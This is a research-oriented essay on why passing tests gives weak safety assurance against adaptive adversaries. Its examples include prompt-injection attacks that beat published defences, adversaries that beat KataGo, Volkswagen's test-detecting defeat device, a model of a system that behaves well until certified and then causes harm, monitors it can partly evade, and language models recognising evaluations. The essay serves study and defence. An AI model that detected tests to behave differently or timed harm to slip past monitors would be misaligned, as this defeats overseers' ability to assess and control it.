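A small $k$ is probably realistic for some physical conditions. Nobody can make fog ten times as common, and a protester who parks lorries across junctions might not even double the number of blocked junctions in a large city. But the limit has to hold for *every* scenario, including those that almost never arise by themselves, such as a stop sign with one particular arrangement of stickers. A person with a packet of stickers can exceed any reasonable $k$ for that scenario in an afternoon. Similarly,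 anyone who can send messages on a network can usually send the same one all day.

For an attacker like this, a better limit is the share $\varepsilon$ of scenarios that he controls. The system meets the natural distribution the rest of the time, so its failure rate is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta + \varepsilon$$

If an attacker's stickers affect one encounter in 10,000 ($\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$), he can raise a natural failure rate of one in a million to about one in 10,000. A fleet operator may be able to tolerate that hundredfold increase, but $\varepsilon$ is much higher for a passenger whose route passes a stickered sign every morning.

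Computer scientists have studied the factor-$k$ adversary in some detail. Haghtalab and colleagues let the adversary choose a new distribution at every step, after seeing all previous steps. They require its density to stay below $1/\sigma$ times that of the uniform distribution, so $1/\sigma$ corresponds to $k$. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same definition and extends its results to any known base distribution, such as a measured natural distribution.

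The main tool is a comparison between the adversary and an observer who watches scenarios arrive naturally and keeps each one with probability $a_i/(k\,w_i)$. The kept scenarios have exactly the adversary's distribution, and the observer keeps one in $k$ on average. A large enough natural sample will therefore contain everything the adversary presents. For 100 scenarios and $k = 10$, 8,800 random draws are enough with 99% probability.

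Haghtalab and colleagues use this to show that a learning program can do almost as well against such an adversary as against random data, even if the adversary reacts to every guess. For example, a program might have to learn a single cut-off, such as the speed above which a car can't stop in time. An adversary with no limit can keep choosing speeds between the highest the program knows to be safe and the lowest it knows to be unsafe, so the program never stops making mistakes. An adversary with a factor-$k$ limit can't keep hitting that gap as it narrows.

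### Two channels that fail together

Redundant designs such as BMW's get their very low failure rates by multiplication. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands should fail together once in a million, because

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B\mid A) = 0.001\times0.001$$

The second 0.001 depends on independence.

Engineers can't be certain of this even without an adversary, which is where Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, begin. They work from the assessor's confidence that two channels are "not worse than independence". Suppose she is 90% sure of it. In the other 10% of cases, the channels might fail together as often as either fails alone, so the probability she can defend is

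$$0.9\times10^{-6}+0.1\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-4}$$

A modest doubt has made the claim a hundred times weaker.

An attacker can raise $P(B\mid A)$ to 1. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle. The camera misses one surface pattern in a thousand, and the radar misses one material in a thousand. An attacker who tests random obstacles against the whole car needs a million tries, on average, to find one that both sensors miss. If he buys the sensors and tests them separately, he needs about 1,000 tries to find a bad pattern and another 1,000 to find a bad material. Then he paints the pattern on the material. The engineers multiplied the two miss rates to get their estimate, but the number of tries he needs only adds up because he can search for each weakness separately. With a third sensor of the same quality, the engineers would claim one failure in a billion,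 and he would need about 3,000 tries.

This works because paint doesn't affect the radar and the material underneath doesn't affect the camera. Engineers cite this separation as a reason to assume the sensors fail independently, but it also lets an attacker work out how to fool each sensor separately.

Langner, whose company sells security software for industrial plants, finds the same gap in plant safety. Analysts often check that no single component failure can have unacceptable consequences, but go no further because they consider simultaneous failures too unlikely. Langner argues that manipulating several components at once is the logical way for an attacker to defeat a design based on the assumption that only one will fail. He thinks the technology to analyse such combinations exists but few people use it.

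### Finding one fault or finding them all

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains why it is so difficult for a defender who can also search for faults to find them before the attacker does. He imagines a product the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

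A million bugs at one per billion hours each amounts to one bug per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same time and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high for the hours stated. Ten million hours should yield about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is

$$1-e^{-10^7/10^9}\approx 1\%$$

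The slip makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is. He also says that Brian will have found the bug after ten years, but given the stated hours, the chance is only about 10%, and Brian would need 69 years for an even chance. By the tenth year Paddy has about ten bugs, and he needs only one that Brian has missed. The chance that Brian has found all ten is about one in 16 billion.

In this example, Paddy searches without feedback, as Brian does, and with a ten-thousandth of Brian's effort. He wins because he can use almost any bug, while Brian has to find the particular ones that Paddy found.

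Anderson considers three possible ways out of this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find one in a year, which is still far less effort than Brian's. One repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. Or designers might make the security-critical part of the system very small. If it contained ten such bugs instead of a million, Paddy would need an average of 100,000 years to find the first. Anderson doubted that suppliers would do this soon, because a small trusted core makes applications harder to write and drives away the developers a platform needs. He says his model applies as long as there are "enough different security vulnerabilities to do statistics". A small core or a common repair helps by leaving too few.

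### Sampling from a stream that reacts

In the examples so far, the tests were over before the adversary began. Operators also sample after release. A network manager may inspect a random share of the traffic, and an adversary who can tell which messages she inspected can change the next one accordingly.

In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) asked whether a random sample is still representative in that situation. In their simplest case, an adversary sends numbers between 0 and 1, and a sampler keeps each one with a fixed probability. The adversary sees whether the sampler kept each number before he sends the next. He always sends the midpoint of his current range, starting with 0.5. If the sampler keeps the number, he moves to the upper half of that range, and if the sampler discards it, he moves to the lower half.

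Suppose the sampler discards 0.5, keeps 0.25, discards 0.375 and keeps 0.3125. Both numbers it kept are smaller than both numbers it discarded. This always happens, because each new number is larger than every number kept so far and smaller than every number discarded. If the sampler keeps 100 numbers out of 1,000, they are the 100 smallest. The sample's median is then close to the 5th percentile of the stream, even though every random choice was fair.

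The attack requires extraordinary precision. Every step halves the range, so after 1,000 steps the adversary is sending numbers with about 300 decimal digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that this is no accident, because a moderately larger sample protects against every strategy when the number of possibilities is limited. Let $R$ be the list of groups whose shares the sample should reproduce, such as "messages longer than 1,000 bytes". A sampler that keeps a random sample of fixed size reproduces all of those shares to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the sample contains at least

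$$\frac{2\left(\ln|R|+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items. The adversary may have unlimited computing power and see the whole sample at all times.

For a million groups, an error of five percentage points and 99% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of about 15,300 items, however long the stream. For a trillion groups it gives about 26,300. If the sender had to fix the whole stream in advance, $\ln|R|$ could be replaced by the VC dimension, a measure of complexity that can be as low as 1 even for an enormous list of groups. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that against an adaptive sender, samples much smaller than $\ln|R|$ fail for some lists with a VC dimension of 1.

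A network manager can get a representative sample of hostile traffic, but only a coarse one. An error of five percentage points is too large for measuring failures that occur once in a thousand messages, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes 38 million items. The sample also represents only what the adversary has already sent, so he can send a million harmless messages, let the manager sample them accurately, and then send a harmful one.

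A data stream can be adaptive even when no one is attacking the program. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give the example of a film service whose recommendations affect what people watch, which affects the next recommendations. Their survey also covers stricter limits for sketches, which are compressed summaries of data. For long streams in which items can be deleted as well as added, the most common kind of sketch needs far more memory than intended to withstand an adaptive adversary. Several known repairs work by hiding the program's random choices from whoever supplies the data.

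### Tuning against the same tests

Developers who keep reusing one test set are in a similar position to the adversary who watches the sampler, because they learn something from each result about which tests the set contains. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many questions a data set of $n$ items can answer accurately if each question may depend on earlier answers. The number can grow exponentially with $n$ when the questions are fixed in advance, but only in proportion to $n$ when adaptive questions are answered with ordinary averages. The problem appears in practice in competitions run by the company Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set. A final evaluation on unused data often shows that they have fitted their models to that set.

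Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how easily this happens. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them evenly into a training set and a test set. Because the labels were random, no rule can predict them correctly more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst selected up to 500 variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each, and predicted the label by a vote among them.

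About 500 of the 10,000 useless variables should pass the analyst's check by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the test labels, but the correlations add up across 500 variables. She measured over 63% accuracy on the test set, but accuracy on fresh data was 50%. She had followed textbook advice by checking every variable on data she hadn't used to find it. Her mistake was to use the same data again for the final score.

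One way to limit the damage is to count how much the developers have learned. Suppose any version chosen without knowledge of the tests has a probability $\beta$ of passing when it should fail. If the developers have received $b$ bits of information about the test set, there are at most $2^b$ histories that could have led to their final version, and the probability of a false pass is at most

$$2^b\beta$$

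Suppose developers can ask ten yes-or-no questions about the test results before they submit a final version. The answers can form 1,024 different sequences, so the developers need about 9,900 failure-free tests instead of 3,000 to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% for a system that fails once in a thousand scenarios. That is still fewer than the 33,000 tests in eleven sets of 3,000. But if each of ten reports names a failing scenario, it reveals about 17 bits instead of one, and this bound requires about 120,000 tests. Using a fresh set of 3,000 for the final version would then take far fewer tests.

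Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a method that releases less information. The developers never see the test set. When they ask how well a version performs, the program compares that version's scores on the training and test sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so the developers learn little beyond that. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. The threshold in that experiment was four percentage points, which is lower than the proof requires, and answers could be off by up to that much.

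The theorem behind Thresholdout allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that the number of times the developers overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. It assumes that the test set is a random sample from a fixed distribution, so the protected score is an average over that distribution and doesn't account for an attacker who changes the distribution after release. Each answer that corrects a misleading training score also uses up part of the developers' overfitting budget. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering and they have to collect new data.

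## How far measured failure rates rise under adaptive attack

Deliberate search finds much of what fixed tests miss, and the clearest evidence comes from defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 published defences they attacked, with success rates above 90% for most. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

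The defences deal with jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. Defenders had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks from four families: gradient-based, reinforcement learning, search-based and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to test it.

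One of the 12, MetaSecAlign, is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to make it ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with AgentDojo's standard injection and 96% with an automated search. Their results for some other systems on the same benchmark were:

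| System | Standard injection | Search, up to 800 attempts | Median attempts when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

(PIGuard is a separate program that tries to detect injections. Spotlighting marks part of the text so that the model can tell trusted material from untrusted.)

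The first percentage column gives the share of scenarios in which one standard text worked, and the second gives the share in which the attacker found at least one text that worked in up to 800 attempts. Persistence alone would account for some of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 800 would almost certainly succeed. So the 96% for MetaSecAlign is closer to the chance that an attacker who keeps trying, and learns from each failure, will eventually get an injection through, not the chance that a given injection will.

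The standard injection also gave developers no basis for choosing between systems. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini without a defence and with seven different ones, and the failure rate was 0% every time. Under search, the rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

### Five hundred people and a prize fund

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. After each submission, participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then try again.

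Most individual submissions failed, though. Only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when a defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Even if submissions were independent and attackers learned nothing between them, a thousand submissions with a 0.2% chance each would have an 86% chance of including at least one success.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% within 800 attempts, and at least one person succeeded in each. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A lone attacker of ordinary skill would therefore do worse than the group's combined 100%.

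Nasr and colleagues attach several caveats to their results. They gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and did not study how much work it took. Some attacks needed only the model's answers, while gradient methods needed its internal values. The search program also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which an outside attacker usually wouldn't have. They also warn that the failure rates may not be comparable across defences, because they largely kept each defence's original benchmark.

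The budget seems the least serious of these for the search attacks. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the system, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Access matters more. Against a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time to check for injected instructions, the search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the method, and still succeeded 76% of the time even without any knowledge of it.

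### Repeat tests in 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested an attacker with less access, one that doesn't know which defence it faces and sees only how often an injection works. The same injection must also work across different users' requests, because someone who plants text in a hotel review can't know what each reader has asked their agent to do.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of those five. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. That is well below the 71% in the table above, but the two studies used different models, attackers and scoring. Nasr and colleagues' search could tailor an injection to each scenario, whereas Ma and colleagues count how many requests a single injection can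 hijack.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports a smaller increase. It compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over defences, the attack success rate rises from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by only 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The best of several fixed attacks is a tougher baseline than a single template, which may partly explain why the increase is smaller. Averages can also hide the worst cases. Some defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had low attack success rates under fixed attacks but rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones.

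Adaptation raises failure rates in all these tests, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the experiment, so pooling the figures into one estimate would be a mistake. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the defence and the human or automated judge. They did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

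### Defences that held

Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take, was the defence that Ma and colleagues' attacker couldn't weaken on GPT-4o-mini. Several other defences that have held up also limit what a deceived model can do, instead of relying on the model or a detector to recognize the deception.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, trying to make a model reveal secrets. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

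The rule of three doesn't apply here because the attacker chose its attempts based on earlier ones, so we can't use it to conclude that the filter's leak rate is below one in 5,000 attacks. The result is good evidence about this attacker but weaker evidence about others.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, "plan-then-execute" agents, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These agents decide what to do before reading any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues' 12 out of 12 is therefore not a fair estimate of the share of all defences that fail. They also point out that plan-then-execute agents can do only a limited set of tasks. An agent asked to "do whatever the email says" can't make its plan without reading the email, and Ma and colleagues found attacks much more successful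 on such open-ended requests.

A defence may also appear to hold because the attack was weak. *RAISED: Self-Distillation for Robustness to Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested its training method with an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness against adaptive attackers, and it claims only that the method resists fixed attacks rather than reporting a success rate of zero. Some zeros in published tables of adaptive results probably also come from attacks that had no successes to learn from.

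### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor resistance to attack might just reflect general unreliability, since it completed only 74% of its AgentDojo tasks with no defence and no attacker. That explanation doesn't work for the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't inspect its internals. With less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

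The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo by leading it into positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, where KataGo fails to detect that the group is in danger. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

People knew about this weakness before anyone trained the adversary. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021. A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which later researchers attribute to him, suggests that the weakness arose because a simple way of judging whether a group is safe would be right in over 99.9% of cases, so training did little to push the network toward a more complicated and more accurate one. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the exceptions hardly mattered in those games, but the adversary made the exception happen in almost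 every game.

### Repairing KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to fix a known failure by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing ring-shaped groups. By May 2023 the repair seemed to have worked. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the new network, even without searching ahead, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries. The original one no longer won any games against a KataGo network with this training, but after further training against that network it won 92%, using only 8% as much computing as the defence had. The developer added examples of the newer attacks, and Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary. It won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 "visits" per move, a measure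 of how far it searches. (Its play is superhuman from about 64.)

A more thorough attempt at repair had an adversary and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, trained against that final defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had never trained against the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute.

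That second adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the training had made some attacks considerably harder. Stopping a known attack also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. The defender learned to handle the versions of the attack it had seen, but it didn't learn the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured, which human novices pick up easily.

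The developer partly blamed KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. The network type therefore can't be the whole cause, though the shortage of ring-shaped groups in self-play still could be.

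These results describe networks from 2024 and earlier, and KataGo may be harder to beat now. Training against a learning attacker has also become more common. *GPT-Red: Automated Red Teaming via Self-Play at Scale* (2026) reports that language models trained this way became steadily more resistant to prompt injection on tests held out of training, which is encouraging because the improvement extended beyond the training attacks. But in Go, defenders also seemed strong against earlier attackers, and their weaknesses appeared only when someone trained a new attacker against the finished program.

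### Random interference and directed interference

Most of these studies compare a fixed attack with an adaptive one. Comparing random and deliberate interference with the same system would test search against sampling more directly. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) does this by removing some of the moves available to game-playing programs. In a family of simplified poker games, an adversary that chose which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531.

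A tester who removed moves at random would therefore have underestimated the damage by more in the larger game. These games are tiny compared with Go or a city street, and the trend might not continue. Still, one would expect this trend if a larger game gives the adversary more places to look and makes random interference less likely to hit the important ones.

Ordinary competition can miss weaknesses that an adaptive opponent exploits. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), programs for a card game are closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The 28-point gap is approximate because there was only one training run for each defending program.

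A tester who uses adversaries still has to choose which ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports testing each agent against 2,328 attackers, trained by three methods with many different settings. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against others. Ranking the agents by average or median score picked one that some attackers could defeat catastrophically over one that had no such failures. Averaging over attackers has the same flaw as a probabilistic coverage argument, because a real attacker can keep whichever method works. The paper also cautions that judging agents only by their worst result can be too conservative when less is at stake.

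### What ordinary users meet

A low measured rate may still be accurate for most users. Someone who asks an agent to compare train times is rarely the target of a determined attacker. Research attackers can also run the system hundreds of times, reset it after each failure and see what it did, which many real attackers can't do.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real attackers. The researchers collected 32,187 prompt injections from live websites that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026, and added several thousand from an earlier collection. Injections from this combined set, replayed unchanged against AI agents, succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. A program then revised each failed injection using feedback from the agent. After revision, the success rate averaged 78.79% across agents, and the highest for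 any agent was 95.41%.

The first figure is the better guide to what users encountered that year, because it comes mostly from text that people had put on real pages. It may be somewhat too low, because the injections best at escaping notice are the most likely to be missing. A page could enter the live-website collection only if a classifier or a set of text patterns flagged it, and it stayed only if at least four of six votes by AI models identified an injection. The second figure may overstate how often a typical website owner's attack would succeed, since the owner can't reset a visitor's agent or read an analysis of why the last attempt failed.

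For an ordinary user, the risk also depends on how often injections appear. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and 2% of injections work. The agent is then hijacked about once in 500,000 pages. If every attacker revised their injections until 79% worked, the agent would be hijacked about once in 12,700 pages, roughly 40 times as often but perhaps still tolerable for someone comparing train times. For a company whose agent must read an email from a particular attacker, the rarity of injections elsewhere doesn't matter, and the risk is close to 79%.

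Whether real attackers will make that effort depends partly on whether they can tell when an attack has worked. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who redirects payments to his own account can tell without seeing inside the agent. He can count the payments, change the attack's wording and see whether more arrive.

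## When the system under test does the searching

The attackers in the Go and prompt-injection experiments were separate from the systems they attacked. But a product can also pass its tests because its makers built it to behave differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars built this way for at least six years. Its engineers knew what a test looked like because regulators publish the details.

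### The Volkswagen defeat device

In a standard emissions test, a car follows a prescribed speed profile on a dynamometer, a fixture that holds it in place while its wheels turn, and technicians measure the exhaust. The American FTP-75 cycle, for example, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It covers 11 miles in 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes), at an average of 21 miles per hour. Every car gets the same test, so the results are comparable, but manufacturers also know exactly what the test leaves out.

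*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs Volkswagen's defeat device from engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software starts a trip in test mode if temperatures and air pressure are within broad limits. It then compares the elapsed time and distance with the profiles of known tests, up to seven of them in later versions. Once the trip no longer matches any profile, the software switches to its settings for ordinary driving. In some cases the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

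Volkswagen had a reason to avoid the clean settings. Recirculating more exhaust gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, short of the 120,000 the rules required.

The detector only had to avoid mistaking a real test for ordinary driving, which would have exposed the scheme. If a commuter's driving happened to match a test profile, the engine ran clean for a while and Volkswagen lost very little. The software therefore treated each drive as a test until something ruled that out.

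Volkswagen put the failures into scenarios that the test didn't include, rather than making failing scenarios more frequent as another attacker might. Ordinary drivers then met those scenarios every day under the natural distribution. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped. If a car had passed FTP-75 3,000 times, it would have been correct to claim with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than one FTP-75 test in a thousand, but that claim wouldn't have covered driving outside the test.

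Road tests don't follow the prescribed profile, so they can reveal the difference between a car's emissions in the laboratory and in normal use. After the scandal broke in 2015, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Most of these manufacturers had not hidden what their cars did, but claimed that exemptions in the rules allowed it, such as the one for protecting the engine.

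A road test shows that emissions are too high but not why. To find the cause, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for Volkswagen's detector, and it found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software versions. They also examined the Fiat 500X, after road tests had raised suspicions about Fiat Chrysler's diesels. Its software cleaned the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. The software contained no test profiles, and a timer like this requires no information about a test except its length.

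Kirill Levchenko, one of the authors, concluded in a news release from UC San Diego that dynamometer testing is "just not enough anymore".

### Good behaviour until the certificate

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a preprint, calculates how much harm this strategy can do to an AI system. The adversary can interfere with the system, for instance by changing the messages that a robot's planning software receives. The adversary may be an outsider, so the result doesn't require the AI to be deceptive. The calculation would be the same if the system itself were the adversary.

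During the assessment, the adversary does nothing, so everything the evaluator sees has the same probabilities as it would for a safe system. Matching only the average failure rate isn't enough, because an evaluator might notice an odd pattern of failures. If the system passes, the evaluator issues a certificate that it can't revoke, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. The adversary can see that the certificate has been issued, and it then starts to use the access it still has.

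The expected number of harmful events, beyond those that a safe system would have caused, is then at least

$$H(v-p)(1-g)$$

Here $H$ is the number of uninspected uses that the certificate permits. The probability of a harmful event in each use is $v$ when the adversary is active and $p$ for a safe system. The remaining symbol, $g$, is the largest acceptable probability that the assessment refuses a certificate to a safe system. (Singh writes $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $\gamma$ for $p$ and $g$.)

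The derivation takes two steps. The inactive adversary looks exactly like a safe system, so it gets the certificate at least as often as a safe system must, which is with probability $1-g$. Each of the $H$ uses that follow then adds $v-p$ expected events. Suppose a certificate permits 1,000 uses, an active adversary causes harm in half of them, a safe system causes harm in 1%, and the assessment must pass at least 95% of safe systems. The excess is

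$$1{,}000\times(0.5-0.01)\times0.95\approx466$$

A safe system would have caused about ten events over the same 1,000 uses.

The formula doesn't include the number of tests, so the excess stays at 466 even if an evaluator runs ten times as many tests or chooses them more cleverly, as long as safe systems still pass 95% of the time. Refusing half of all safe systems would cut the excess to 245, but that is a wasteful way to reduce harm. Shorter certificates don't help by themselves. Ten certificates for 100 uses each permit the same total if the adversary behaves well in every renewal test and the evaluator ignores what happened between tests.

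If the total amount of work is fixed, a later certificate leaves the adversary fewer jobs in which to do harm. Suppose a robot will do 100 jobs, including those in the assessment. A test that certifies it after 20 jobs leaves the adversary 80, while one that takes 60 leaves 40, even if both tests pass safe robots equally often. Delaying the certificate until the last job would leave none, but the harm would then begin in whatever work the certificate permits next.

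The test's guarantee still holds. In the kind of test that Singh analyses, the evaluator names an unacceptable failure rate, and a system that fails at least that often throughout the assessment has only a small chance of being certified, even if the trials aren't independent. But the adversary never fails that often during the assessment, so the guarantee doesn't limit its chance of being certified. It is a mistake to read a guarantee about the assessment as a prediction about the next 1,000 uses.

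In Singh's simulated robot and banking tasks, interference that began after certification caused many violations. A language model instructed to attack could use noisy hints about whether the assessment had ended to time its interference.

### Monitoring with the power to revoke

The obvious repair is to keep monitoring the system and withdraw its certificate if too many harmful events occur. Singh proposes a monitor that accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that the event rate is at or below a reference rate $p_0$. To test for a higher rate $r$, the monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $r/p_0$ after each harmful event and by $(1-r)/(1-p_0)$ after each use without one. With a reference rate of 1% and a suspected rate of 50%, an event multiplies the score by 50 and a use without one roughly halves it. The monitor does this for many values of $r$ at once and averages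 the scores. When the average reaches $1/\alpha$, the system stops permanently. A system that stays at or below the reference rate has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever being stopped.

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the alarm sounds when the average score reaches 20. It would then nearly always stop the adversary in the example, which causes harm in half of all uses, by the first or second event.

An adversary that knows about the monitor would act less often. Singh proves a limit on how many events it can cause beyond what the reference rate allows, and this limit holds for every possible sequence of events. With a reference rate of 1% and the same alarm level, the limit is about 133 extra events for 1,000 uses and about 1,400 for 100,000 uses. An unmonitored adversary could cause 46,550 extra events in 100,000 uses. The adversary can therefore still do some harm under monitoring, but the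 harm grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses.

Averaging over many rates is important for this result. Suppose the monitor looked only for a harm rate of 50%, and the adversary caused harm in 10% of uses. The monitor's score would tend to fall over time, so if the first few uses didn't trigger the alarm, later ones probably wouldn't either.

Singh also tried the monitor against an attacker who knew its rule and could see its current score. Over 24 banking tasks, the average number of violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81. The monitor stopped 45 of 48 runs, and the average number of tasks carried out fell from 24 to about 12. Violations per task carried out fell less, from 50% to 31%, so much of the reduction in violations came from carrying out fewer tasks. That may be worthwhile for a bank under attack, but the bank loses about half of its agent's output. The monitor raised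 no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack, which by the rule of three is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

The guarantee covers the number of events but not how bad each one is, and the monitor reacts only after an event has happened. Stopping after the second event is a success if each one puts a few hundred dollars in the wrong account. But if a single event is a released pathogen or a collision at motorway speed, the alarm comes too late and a limit of 133 events offers no protection. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of outcomes, because it can't count a theft that nobody notices.

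### Can language models tell a test from real use?

A language model isn't given a certificate, so to copy Singh's adversary it would have to infer from its inputs whether it was being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) concluded that models often can. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, models were shown pairs containing a record of real use and a synthetic copy. Opus 5 told them apart 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, did so 72% of the time.

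In the same evaluation, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in only 9.8% of cases. AISI attributes the low figure mainly to new methods for making tests realistic. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's summary of results for another model, Mythos 5, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words.

The testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo therefore warned, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

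A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. If that holds for the models now in use, their test scores are probably a fair guide to their average behaviour. The finding is less reassuring about rare, serious failures, because they hardly change an average.

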